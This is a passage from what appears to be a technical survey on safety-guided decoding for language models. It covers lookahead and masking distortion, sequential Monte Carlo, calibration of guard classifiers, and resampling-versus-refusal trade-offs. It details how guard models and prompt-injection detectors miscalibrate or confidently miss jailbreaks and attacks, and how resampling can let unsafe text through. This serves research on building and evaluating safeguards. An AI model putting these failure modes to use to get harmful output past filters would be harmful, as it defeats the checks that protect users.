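*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested masking on Qwen3-8B by having it write strings of balanced brackets, nested at most three deep and at most 16 characters long. The total variation distance between the distribution of masked outputs and the conditioned distribution was 0.996, where 1 means no overlap. This case is extreme because the model would write a valid string without masking only about once in ten million attempts. For JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid strings, the distance ranged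 from 0.17 to 0.68. For a toy model on the bracket task, the distance was 0.418, and masked strings averaged 5.85 characters instead of the correct 2.77.

According to Alpay and Senturk, masking is exact at a given step only if every allowed token is equally likely to lead to a valid ending. They prove that the divergence at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the highest such probability to the lowest. The same bound applies to a safety classifier that allows every token. If the candidates' safety values all lie between 0.9 and 1, the divergence is at most 0.11. In the dangerous-request example, the bound is 4.6 and the actual divergence is 1.9. Ignoring later tokens therefore causes little divergence on ordinary prompts, where nearly every continuation is safe, and much more where the generator is inclined to comply with a harmful request.

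A correction that takes little compute can remove much of the distortion. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to predict whether the finished text will be valid, using information the masking program already has about its position in the grammar. For each grammar, they train it on 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the generator. On 14 grammars for logical formulas, the corrected distributions were on average four to five times closer to the target than those from masking, measured by KL divergence. The logistic regression version took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for a method that learns from its own failed attempts while sampling.

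Bad lookahead can be worse than none, though. When Özgü and colleagues gave the predictor only the candidate token, its divergence on one database query was 1.99, compared with 0.08 for masking. When Nie and colleagues looked just one token ahead, the distance fell from 0.418 to 0.359 on the brackets but rose from 0.575 to 0.622 on one JSON format.

### From valid text to safe text

A parser can check with certainty whether a string is valid. Masking therefore guarantees valid output, even with distorted probabilities, as long as the text finishes within the length limit. Dang and colleagues found that a model sometimes keeps opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. Checking whether a valid ending still fits raised the share of valid JSON from 95% to 100% and added almost no time. A safety system can't offer the same guarantee, because a classifier only estimates whether the finished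 response is safe. Better lookahead brings the output closer to what the classifier accepts, including any harmful text it accepts by mistake.

Grammar constraints also create dead ends, which are rare in safety. Once a JSON string contains a misplaced bracket, no continuation can make it valid. But a chatbot can begin to comply with a dangerous request and then stop and decline, so a safe ending remains possible after almost any opening. A mask that removed only tokens with no possible safe ending would remove almost nothing until harmful text had already appeared. A safety system therefore has to estimate accurately how *likely* a safe ending is.

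Nie and colleagues prove a bound that shows how good. If every estimated value is within δ of the true one, the error in the next-token distribution is at most

δ / (V − δ)

in total variation distance, where V is the average true value of the allowed tokens. An error of 0.05 can shift the probabilities by at most 6 percentage points when V is 0.9, but by up to 86 points when V is 0.108. In the example, scoring the agreeable opening at 0.06 instead of 0.01 raises its probability from 8% to 35%. The classifier therefore has to be most accurate on the prompts where safe responses are rarest.

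The size of the distortion in real safety systems is unknown. Nobody can list all the safe responses to a prompt, so there is no figure for safety comparable to the 0.996 measured on brackets.

### Rejecting whole responses

An output gate that discards unsafe responses and resamples is a form of rejection sampling. It needs no lookahead and is exact if the classifier is perfect, but if the classifier makes mistakes, each further attempt gives a harmful response another chance to pass.

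Rejection sampling would take about nine attempts on average for the dangerous request, but it becomes impractical when acceptable text is very rare. In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) deliberately chose a rare kind of text to sample from a small story-writing model. Rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of the stories under a moderate version of their target and 0.06%, or about one in 1,700, under a strict version.

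A program can also estimate each candidate token's safety value by sampling several completions after it, as StreamGuard does for its training prefixes. In Nie and colleagues' bracket experiment, sampling eight completions per candidate reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.018. But this took 86 runs of the generator per token written, so they recommend it for checking estimates that need less computation rather than for live use.

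### Sequential Monte Carlo

*Sequential Monte Carlo* checks responses while they are still unfinished. It keeps several partial responses, called *particles*, and gradually moves its effort towards the promising ones. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, guide the process with a *twist function*, a learned estimate of the final score that a partial response will receive. When the final score is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, the ideal twist is the safety value. In the simplest version, the program repeats three steps:

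1. Extend each particle by one token from the generator.
2. Give each particle a weight equal to its new estimated value divided by its previous one.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old set, with replacement, in proportion to the weights.

At the last token, the classifier's score for the complete response replaces the estimate. Suppose ten particles start on the dangerous request, and nine begin agreeably while one declines. Each agreeable particle has a weight proportional to 0.01, and the refusal has a weight proportional to 0.99, so each new particle has an 8% chance of copying an agreeable one, as in the exact rule. But there is a 35% chance that all ten begin agreeably, which leaves no refusal to copy, and the program then has to search for a safe ending among agreeable responses. With more particles, it is less likely that all of them begin agreeably.

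Drawing each token from the reweighted distribution is more efficient than drawing it from the generator. The weight at each step is then the sum of the reweighted probabilities before rescaling, divided by the previous estimate. Ordinary reweighting divides by this sum and discards it, which causes the distortion. Sequential Monte Carlo corrects this by keeping the sum in the weight. In the three-bit example, masking gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the other two strings 1/4 each. The sums at each step multiply to 1/4 for 100 and 1/2 for each of the others, so probability times weight is 1/8 for all three.

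If the safety values are exact, all the weights equal 1 and resampling is unnecessary. Even if they are poor, the method approaches the correct distribution as the number of particles grows, because the final weights use the real classifier. The product of the average weights is also an unbiased estimate of V₀, however accurate the safety values are, so it can be used to measure how dangerous the prompt is.

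This takes roughly as much compute as running the generator once per particle, plus the compute for the twist function. The system also can't safely show the user text as it is generated, because a later resampling step may discard it.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, drawing tokens from the reweighted distribution needed far fewer particles than drawing them from the generator, and resampling then made no visible difference. The training method mattered more. In the test where a small model wrote stories, twists trained with FUDGE's objective gave a divergence of 3.24 from the target, compared with 1.11 for twists trained by contrasting samples from the target with samples from the current approximation. Both this test and the one by Kim and colleagues steered *towards* unwanted text, which developers can use to look for failures. These experiments show how well the method can reach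 a rare target, but not how much safer it would make a chatbot.

Kim and colleagues found that a small twist network learns poorly when the target is very rare, so the resulting particles don't represent the target well. In general, bad twists can leave nearly all the particles as copies of a few early ones. Kim and colleagues addressed the problem by retraining the generator on the method's own outputs, which reduced the divergence from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round and 7.02 after two.

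Dang and colleagues tested whether better lookahead improves practical results. They had Llama-3.1-8B write calls to software functions, using either a lookahead model or masking to choose the tokens. With two particles, 69.2% of the calls were correct with lookahead and 68.2% with masking. With 16 particles, 71.6% were correct with lookahead and 69.7% with masking. On database queries, lookahead was worse with one particle (56.2% against 59.8%) and better with eight (69.1% against 67.2%). Correcting even a substantial distortion may therefore change the quality of individual outputs only slightly.

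### Learned lookahead

Meng and colleagues' method, *NADO*, trains a smaller network to learn the safety value directly and uses that value in the exact rule, without particles. Like FUDGE, it trains on labelled prefixes, but they always come from the generator it will steer. The network scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, so each token takes at most about twice as long as with the generator alone.

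NADO adds a second training objective, which penalises any difference between the estimate for a prefix and the weighted average of the estimates one token later. For true safety values, the two are equal. If they are also equal for the estimates, the estimates need no rescaling at any step and the intermediate ones cancel, as in the exact rule, so only the errors at the start and end remain.

Meng and colleagues prove how much consistency helps. If every estimate is within a factor δ of the true value, the divergence over a response of L tokens is less than (2L + 2) × ln δ without consistency and less than 2 × ln δ with it. For estimates within 10% and a response of 200 tokens, the limits are 38 and 0.19. The first limit is too loose to be useful. But staying within 10% is hard when the true value is 0.01, since the estimate then has to fall between about 0.009 and 0.011. Training only encourages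 consistency, so real systems will fall between the two cases.

The experiments tested NADO on including required keywords and producing formal translations. It included almost all the keywords. On translation, it produced formal text more often than FUDGE and scored 3 points higher on BLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation. These results provide little evidence about safety. A later paper, *DiNADO* (2023), corrects flaws in the original implementation and again tests on translation and keywords.

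### Exact lookahead in a simpler model

Calculating safety values exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, which is impossible for a large language model. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) instead does the calculation in a *hidden Markov model* trained to imitate the generator. This simpler model moves between a fixed set of internal states and picks each token according to its current state. Its future tokens depend on the past only through that state, so a program can average over all possible continuations without listing them.

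The classifier has to be simple too. TRACE gives each vocabulary token a weight between 0 and 1, and a response's score is the product of its tokens' weights. The program works backwards from the end of the response, where no tokens remain and the expected product is 1, and calculates the expected product of the remaining weights for each state. It does this once and reuses the results for every prompt.

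Suppose the model had only two states, a polite one with an expected future product of 0.95 and a hostile one with 0.30. A candidate word that makes the hostile state 80% likely would get 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.43, while one that makes it 10% likely would get about 0.89. TRACE multiplies each figure by the weights of the words so far, including the candidate, and uses the result to reweight the generator's probability. A harmless word can therefore lose probability because of what tends to follow it.

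Of these methods, TRACE has the most direct evidence on detoxification. Weng and colleagues followed the DExperts test setup with GPT-2 Large. They also fine-tuned the generator with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected texts.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 |
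| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 |
| TRACE, adjusted for stricter control | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 |

TRACE matched fine-tuning at reducing toxicity and kept the text as varied as the original generator's, while DPO made it noticeably less varied. On Gemma-2B, TRACE reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 23% to 2%, while DPO reduced it to 6%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, rated TRACE's text slightly less toxic than DPO's but slightly less fluent.

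Weng and colleagues also report a much lower toxicity rate for TRACE than for earlier decoding methods, listing 12.8% for DExperts and 21.7% for GeDi, but they took most of these figures from older papers. In the original DExperts test, GPT-2 Large alone had a rate of 52%, about twice its rate in the newer test. The toxicity scorer had probably changed between the two tests. DExperts cut toxicity about fourfold from its baseline and TRACE cut it about tenfold from its own, so TRACE may well be better, but the raw percentages exaggerate the difference.

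TRACE took about 1.1 times as long as the generator alone when writing one response at a time, and training the weights for a new attribute took about ten seconds. The extra generation time depends heavily on the setup. When Dang and colleagues used hidden Markov models for lookahead with Llama-3.1-8B and generated 16 responses at once, generation took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

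TRACE's calculation is exact only for the simpler hidden Markov model and the word-based classifier, so its errors depend on how closely these match the real generator and real harm. Training the hidden Markov model on 1 million samples instead of 10 million made little difference on Gemma-2B, raising the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 2% to 3%. The classifier is the more serious limit. Weng and colleagues found that it predicted toxicity clearly less well than a neural network but was good enough for their test, probably because toxic text usually contains toxic words. Dangerous instructions often don't, so a classifier that multiplies word weights can miss them, as a word-list filter can.

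## Calibrating the classifier and seeing what its errors do

A classifier can rank texts correctly by how dangerous they are and still give them the wrong scores. An output gate with a well-chosen cutoff needs only the ranking, but reweighting multiplies token probabilities by the scores, so errors in the scores change the generated text even if the classifier never confuses a harmful token with a harmless one.

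### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of these errors is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort a classifier's predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct predictions, and then average the gaps:

ECE = sum over all bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

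Here n is the number of predictions in a bin and N is the total. Suppose one bin holds 80 of 100 predictions, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%. A second bin holds the other 20, with an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 60%. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 9 points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is better suited to classifiers that assign labels than to ones that reweight tokens. It puts a text scored 0.02 safe in the same bin as one scored 0.98, because the classifier is equally confident about both. It also measures error as a difference, which can hide large relative errors in low scores. If a token should score 0.01 but the classifier gives it 0.001, the difference is only 0.009, but the product gives the token a tenth of the weight it should have. It is therefore better to bin by the safety scores themselves and,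 for low scores, to check the ratio between the score and the correct value as well as the difference.

### How errors pass through each rule

The *log-odds* of a score s are ln(s / (1 − s)), the number that most classifiers compute before the logistic function turns it into a probability. An overconfident classifier produces log-odds that are too far from zero. Suppose a classifier triples the log-odds. A score of 0.1 becomes 0.0014 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.23, so the ratio between them rises from 4 to about 167. But 0.6 becomes 0.77 and 0.9 becomes 0.999, so the ratio between those scores falls from 1.5 to about 1.3.

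When a score is near zero, it almost equals its odds, so tripling the log-odds nearly cubes the score. Overconfidence therefore acts like a strength of about 3 when every option looks risky, and has little effect when the options look safe. The effect is worst on sensitive but harmless topics. Suppose a nurse asks about the lethal dose of a painkiller, and the generator gives a direct answer a probability of 0.9 and an evasive one 0.1. Both answers are harmless, but because of the subject, the classifier scores them only 0.1 and 0.4. Multiplying by these scores raises the evasive answer's probability to 31%, while tripling their log-odds first raises it to 95%.

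The next table shows three errors applied to the four example tokens, whose true safety values are 0.02, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95. A token's true safety value is the chance of a safe response if the unmodified generator writes everything after that token.

| Classifier's scores | Plain product | Exponential, strength 4.7 | Cutoff at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74% | 81% | 73% |
| Log-odds tripled | 74% | 79% | 73% |
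| Log-odds lowered by 3 | 84% | 64% | No token passes |
| Log-odds raised by 3 | 57% | 71% | 73% |

Tripling the log-odds barely matters here because three of the four tokens are fairly safe. It can't change which tokens pass a cutoff of 0.5, since it never moves a score across 0.5, but it can cause errors at other cutoffs. With a cutoff of 0.2, the filter would wrongly reject a token with a value of 0.3, because the overconfident classifier scores it at 0.07. A token with a value of 0.7 would get a score of 0.93, so a cutoff of 0.8 would wrongly let it through.

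A classifier that scores everything too low or too high can shift the log-odds of every score by a constant. When scores are low, this shift multiplies them all by nearly the same factor, which cancels when the products are renormalized. For example, lowering the log-odds by 3 changes the ratio between scores of 0.04 and 0.01 only from 4 to 4.1. When scores are high, the shift doesn't cancel. It raises the ratio between the scores of tokens D and B from 1.6 to 7, which makes the product stricter. With the cutoff method, all four tokens now score below 0.5, so the program has to use its fallback.

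Under the exponential rule, a classifier whose scores are too low makes the text less safe. The scores move closer to zero, which shrinks the differences between them, and token A's probability rises from 2.7% to 24%. Under the product, the text becomes less safe when the scores are too high. A's score then rises from 0.02 to 0.29, and its probability from 2.7% to 23%. Either error also distorts the sum of the product's weights before rescaling, which a system may monitor to decide when to fall back. The correct sum is 0.37, but it drops to 0.09 when the scores are too low and rises to 0.63 when they are too high.

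Einbinder and colleagues prove a bound on errors for exponential reweighting, and their argument carries over to the power rule, which is an exponential of the score's logarithm. If every score is within a factor k of the safety value, and γ is the strength, errors can shift at most this share of the probability between tokens:

(k^γ − 1) / (k^γ + 1)

For scores within 10% of the truth, the limit is 5% at a strength of 1 and 23% at a strength of 5. For scores off by up to a factor of 2, the limit is 33% at a strength of 1 and 94% at a strength of 5. A high strength therefore needs a much better calibrated classifier.

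Some of these errors don't change which tokens the filter removes if its cutoff is set by conformal calibration. The cutoff is one of the classifier's scores, so if the classifier distorts all its scores in the same way and keeps their order, the cutoff moves with them and the filter removes the same tokens. This no longer holds if the distortion differs between topics or begins after calibration. It also doesn't hold for random errors, such as those in Einbinder and colleagues' noise test, because they change the order of the scores.

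### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine public guard models on twelve benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. Both exceed 10%, a level that Liu and colleagues describe as typically poor. WildGuard's ECE also varied widely across prompt sets, from 4.4% to 33.8%. Overconfidence was the common fault, with several guards giving most of their predictions a confidence above 90%.

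On jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round a model's safety training, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts it caught with the share of its alarms that were right. More than 20 points of the ECE must come from underconfidence, meaning predictions that were right more often than the guard's confidence implied. This is because overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong predictions, which is at most about 13% with that F1. In a reweighting system, underconfident scores would weaken the penalty on harmful tokens.

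Calibration also depends on which model wrote the response. On answers to jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for text from Qwen and 37.3% for text from Koala. Llama Guard's ranged from 10.5% for Llama 2 to 49.4% for Solar. Some of these subsets may be small, since two guards had a perfect F1 on Qwen's answers, but the differences are large enough to consider when choosing a guard for a particular generator.

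*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) later tried to improve calibration by changing what the guard learns. Its guard, *LLaDA-Guard*, compares how well each label predicts the text, instead of predicting the label directly. It hides 15% of the response's tokens at random and predicts them twice, once given the label "safe" and once given "unsafe". It repeats this with three random selections and converts the average difference in log-probability into a probability of harm. GeDi applies the same idea to left-to-right prediction. Because the comparison depends on how well each label predicts the whole text, Lek and colleagues expect the guard to rely less on single alarming phrases.

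Across seven benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875, compared with 0.138 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 0.109 for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 was close behind at 0.095, though it classified less accurately. When Lek and colleagues used LLaDA-Guard's own weights to predict the label directly, accuracy fell. They did not compare calibration in that test, so the better calibration may come partly from the underlying model or its training data. Steering with this method also takes a lot of computation, because three selections under two labels require six passes for each candidate token, or 120 passes for 20 candidates.

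Many guards partly grade the prompt when they should grade the response. Lek and colleagues built 250 pairs in which the same safe response followed a safe prompt and an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised Qwen3Guard's average probability of harm by 0.39 and WildGuard's by 0.29, but LLaDA-Guard's by only 0.10. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard a blank response to grade. The average probability they assigned to "safe" was about 62% after safe prompts and between 16% and 29% after unsafe ones.

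Giving a blank response to a dangerous request a low safety score is an error for a guard that should detect harm in the response, but it could be correct for a classifier that forecasts whether the finished response will be safe, if the generator usually complies. In either case, the prompt shifts all the candidates' scores together, which disrupts a cutoff more than the product when the scores are low.

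Unfamiliar formats cause even larger calibration errors. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on records of AI agents using tools and on custom safety policies. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 2% to 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, but 39% to 49% on the new formats. Every public guard tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one new format. A developer who adds tool use to a chatbot therefore can't assume that the old calibration still holds.

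Published calibration errors can differ even for the same guard and benchmark. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Pham and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.5% for the smallest Qwen3Guard, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8%. Lek and colleagues used the guard's strict setting, so the gap may come from how the two papers treated its "controversial" label. A published ECE is a poor guide to the calibration of a system that extracts its scores differently.

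### What a low average error can hide

Good calibration is useful only if the classifier can also tell safe candidates from unsafe ones. A classifier that scores every candidate at 0.86, the share of safe responses in the HH-RLHF calibration data, would have an ECE near zero on that data. But it would have no effect on decoding, because equal scores cancel when the probabilities are renormalized.

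An average can also hide rare errors. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document that a language model will read. On one test with 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, a detector had an ECE of 0.062 overall and 0.907 on the attacks alone. Attacks made up only 7% of the test, so the error on them adds only about 0.065 to the average. Biswas proves that m confident misses among N texts can add at most m/N to the overall ECE. As harmless texts become more common, that contribution approaches zero, even though each miss is as bad as before.

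The figure of 0.907, however, is the average distance between the detector's scores on attacks and 1, so it doesn't measure calibration error alone. A detector that couldn't distinguish attacks from ordinary documents, and scored everything at 0.07, would be perfectly calibrated overall and still have an error of 0.93 on the attacks. Biswas also stresses that the detectors were at least 99% sure of the attacks they missed. Much of this confidence follows from the cutoffs, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028, because any score below such a cutoff implies at least a 97% probability that the document is harmless.

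Confident misses still matter a great deal for reweighting because increasing the strength can't make up for them. If the classifier gives a harmful continuation a safety score of 0.99, the plain product leaves its weight almost unchanged, and even a strength of 30 only reduces it to 74% of its original value.

A model's probabilities can rank cases usefully even when they are poorly calibrated. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to predict whether a guard's decision was correct and tested them on unseen datasets. The model with the best average ECE, 0.206, still ranked correct decisions above incorrect ones about 78% of the time. Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading the probabilities as estimates of accuracy and recommend choosing operating points from tested rankings. This advice can be applied to a token threshold, but not to multiplying token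 probabilities by classifier scores, because the product depends on the scores' absolute values.

### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

*Temperature scaling* divides every log-odds by a constant T:

corrected score = σ(log-odds / T)

where σ is the logistic function. The builder chooses the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability on held-out data. A T above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and a T of 3 exactly undoes tripled log-odds. The order of the scores stays the same, and so does the side of 0.5 that each one falls on.

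The method works well when the held-out data resemble the real data. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a single temperature reduced one guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others, which is closer to what many developers would have to do. On responses, ECE improved by only 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards and worsened for MD-Judge, the best calibrated.

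Temperature can't remove a constant shift in the guard's log-odds. *Contextual calibration* tries to do so without any labelled data. The program gives the guard a meaningless input, such as a blank space, then divides each label's probability for a real text by that label's probability for the meaningless input, and renormalises. This subtracts the meaningless input's log-odds from the real text's. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 90.5% chance of being safe, so after the correction, a real prompt needs an original score above 90.5% to count as more likely safe than not.

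This reduced the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, but on responses it helped only two of nine and raised MD-Judge's ECE from 11.4% to 33.3%. It is an even worse fit for a forecast, because a blank response to a dangerous request has a safety value of its own, and subtracting that value would erase correct information. *Batch calibration* replaces the blank with the average over a batch of real texts. This can also erase correct information, because if most of the batch is truly harmful, the method treats the harm as bias.

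With some labelled data, a builder can fit both corrections at once using *Platt scaling*, which replaces the log-odds with a × log-odds + b. Here a rescales the log-odds, as the temperature does, and b removes the shift.

This kind of correction cannot fix a classifier that errs differently on different inputs. On the unfamiliar formats, Pham and colleagues' retrained guard had an average ECE of about 30% without calibration. Temperature scaling reduced it to 18.5% and contextual calibration to 15.3%. Changing the training reduced it to 7.9%. The new training presented each case as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log, and penalised the guard when its confidence was higher than its consistency across these versions justified.

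### Why prefixes need their own calibration

A guard trained only on complete responses can have a very low ECE on them and still be badly calibrated on prefixes. For example, if 70% of the responses that begin "The lock on a door like this" end safely, the guard may still score this opening at 0.98 rather than 0.7, because nothing in the opening itself is harmful.

Scores for unfinished text can also jump. Lek and colleagues showed several guard models test prompts a tenth at a time. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often went from a low probability of harm to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score rose more gradually. A steering classifier that behaved this way would reduce the probability of a word that completes a suspicious phrase to almost zero, before the rest of the sentence could show that the phrase was harmless.

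Pooling prefixes of all lengths hides another kind of error. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 prefixes at 0.8. Of the 500 short ones, 65% end safely, and of the 500 long ones, 95% do. The bin looks perfectly calibrated because 80% end safely overall, but the classifier overestimates safety by 15 points near the start of a response, where the choice of token most affects what follows.

Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so its scores may also be wrong for a generator that samples at a higher temperature.

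### How steering changes the distribution

Reweighting changes which texts the classifier scores, so it can make a calibrated classifier miscalibrated. Suppose that, without steering, 1,000 responses have a score of 0.8 at the twentieth token. Of these, 750 opened with alarming words and then turned into warnings, and 90% of them end safely. The other 250 never looked alarming, and only half of them end safely. In total, 800 end safely, which matches the score. Now suppose reweighting penalises the alarming openings and reduces the first group to 250. Of the 500 responses left, 70% end safely, so a score of 0.8 is now too high.

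Reweighting also favours tokens that the classifier overrates. Suppose two equally likely tokens each have a 50% chance of leading to a safe response, but the classifier scores them at 0.25 and 0.75. Reweighting makes the second token three times as likely as the first, so the chosen token has an average score of 0.625. At a strength of 5, the average is almost 0.75, but the chance of a safe response is still 50%. A higher strength can therefore raise the system's average safety score without making its responses safer.

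### A procedure for repairing the scores

A builder can correct the scores as follows:

1. Choose prompts that resemble real use, including harmless questions about sensitive topics, and keep them out of the classifier's training data.
2. Sample responses from the generator that the system will steer, some with reweighting and some without, and cut them off at various lengths.
3. Add prefixes that end in candidates the sampler scored but didn't choose, since sampled text alone contains few of the safe but unlikely options.
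4. Let the unmodified generator finish each prefix, and have a judge label the result safe or unsafe.
5. Plot the share of safe endings against the score, with separate curves for different positions in the response and different topics.
6. Fit a temperature, or Platt scaling if the curves are also shifted, on half the data and check it on the other half. If the curves differ clearly, fit each position or topic separately.
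7. Choose the strength again, because the old value may have been compensating for errors that are now gone. Then repeat the procedure from step 2 with the new strength.

Step 4 uses the unmodified generator because the safety value assumes that this generator writes the rest of the response. Continuations written with reweighting would measure the safety of the complete system, which is useful to know but isn't the value Bayes' rule requires. The classifier also needs to be recalibrated when the generator, sampling temperature or response format changes.

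One continuation per prefix is enough for the plots, because each bin averages over many prefixes. With 400 prefixes in a bin, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough for a score of 0.6 but not for one of 0.01, because the relative error in a score carries over to the product. Estimating a safety value of 0.01 to within 10% of its value takes about 10,000 continuations.

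The judge's mistakes also limit how well the scores can be checked. If it wrongly labels 5% of unsafe responses as safe, prefixes with a safety value of 0.01 will appear to have a value of about 0.06, and more data won't remove the error. The scores nearest zero, which determine how closely the product approaches a veto, are therefore the hardest to check.

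## Deciding what happens when everything is rejected, and what can then be guaranteed

A safety filter has to reassign the probability it takes away from rejected responses. Reweighting and token thresholds share it among the remaining candidates when they renormalise, while an output gate can turn it into refusals. This choice affects how often users get an answer and, because real classifiers make mistakes, how much harmful text gets through.

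### Trying again or refusing

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of unsafe responses and wrongly rejects 2% of safe ones, and 10% of the generator's responses to a prompt are unsafe. Out of 1,000 responses, the classifier accepts 5 of the 100 unsafe ones and 882 of the 900 safe ones. A system that refuses after the first rejection releases an unsafe response 0.5% of the time and refuses 11.3% of the time. A system that resamples until the classifier accepts a response never refuses, and 0.56% of its responses (5 in 887) are unsafe. Resampling is better here because it avoids the refusals with almost no increase in unsafe responses.

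A more dangerous prompt reverses this. If 99.9% of the generator's responses are unsafe, then out of 100,000 the classifier accepts 4,995 unsafe ones and 98 safe ones. The gate still releases unsafe text 5% of the time. Resampling until acceptance releases unsafe text 98% of the time, because the classifier accepts far more unsafe responses than safe ones. A system that refuses after ten failed tries releases unsafe text about 40% of the time.

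For the general formulas, let u be the unsafe share of the generator's responses, m the classifier's miss rate and f its rate of wrongly rejecting safe responses. Each try passes with probability

a = u × m + (1 − u) × (1 − f)

If the system allows up to N tries and then refuses,

chance of an unsafe response = (u × m / a) × [1 − (1 − a)^N]

chance of a refusal = (1 − a)^N

The fraction u × m / a is the unsafe share of accepted responses, which is the same on every try. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one try passes. Setting N to 1 gives u × m, the result for the gate. As N grows, the chance of an unsafe response approaches u × m / a.

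| Unsafe share of the generator's responses | Refuse after one try | Refuse after ten tries | Resample until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% unsafe, 11.3% refused | 0.56% unsafe, almost none refused | 0.56% unsafe |
| 60% | 3.0% unsafe, 57.8% refused | 7.1% unsafe, 0.4% refused | 7.1% unsafe |
| 99.9% | 5.0% unsafe, 94.9% refused | 40% unsafe, 59% refused | 98% unsafe |

Resampling multiplies the *odds* of an unsafe response by m / (1 − f), or about 1/20, whatever the prompt. That is a large improvement when the odds start at 1 to 9, but it only lowers odds of 999 to 1 to about 51 to 1. The gate multiplies the *probability* by m, so it releases unsafe text at most 5% of the time.

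Reweighting should be grouped with resampling in this comparison. With perfect lookahead, a token-level veto based on this classifier's verdicts would produce exactly the distribution in the last column. If the classifier gives graded scores instead of verdicts, the average score of unsafe responses replaces m and the average score of safe ones replaces 1 − f.

The formulas assume that tries are independent and error rates are fixed. Tries are independent if the sampler draws fresh random numbers for each one, but real error rates differ between prompts. At the opposite extreme from a fixed rate, a classifier could average the same 5% by missing every unsafe response to 5% of prompts and none to the rest. On prompts where 99.9% of responses are unsafe, resampling would then release unsafe text about 5% of the time, no more often than the gate, though it would need about 1,000 tries to find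 each safe response. A real classifier with this average would release unsafe text on such prompts between 5% and 98% of the time.

### How many tries to allow

A rejection is also evidence that the prompt is dangerous. Suppose 99% of prompts are ordinary and 1% of the responses to them are unsafe, while the other 1% of prompts are dangerous and 99.9% of the responses to them are unsafe. With the same classifier, ordinary prompts pass on the first try 97% of the time, so few of them need a second. Dangerous prompts therefore make up 1% of first tries, 25% of second tries and 91% of third tries.

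The best limit on the number of tries then depends on how bad an unsafe response is. If a safe answer scores 1, a refusal 0, and an unsafe response −10, the system should refuse after two rejected tries. If an unsafe response scores −100, it should refuse after one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming. They had language models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of hidden tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of tries, because the models solved the easy tasks early and the hard ones remained. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for Code Llama, and they could not explain the difference. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one,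 the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models, even ignoring the cost of computation. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to recheck mathematics solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts judged 28% of the solutions wrong when the problem had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models given the same task found far fewer errors, judging at most 24% of solutions wrong even in the hardest group. A developer who uses another model to measure a filter's misses may therefore badly underestimate them.

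When the tries run out, the safest response is a fixed refusal, because the program inserts the text and the generator can't drift into something harmful, as it did in the middle of the Molotov cocktail refusal. Value-filtered decoding instead keeps the least bad of the rejected tokens. Plain reweighting needs the check on the sum of its weights to trigger a refusal, and that check is most useful on the first few tokens, before the user has seen any of the response.

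### Consensus sampling

The classifier's misses limit the protection in all these systems. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a bound that involves no classifier. Their method uses k language models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It runs for up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a complete response from it.
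2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this response.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
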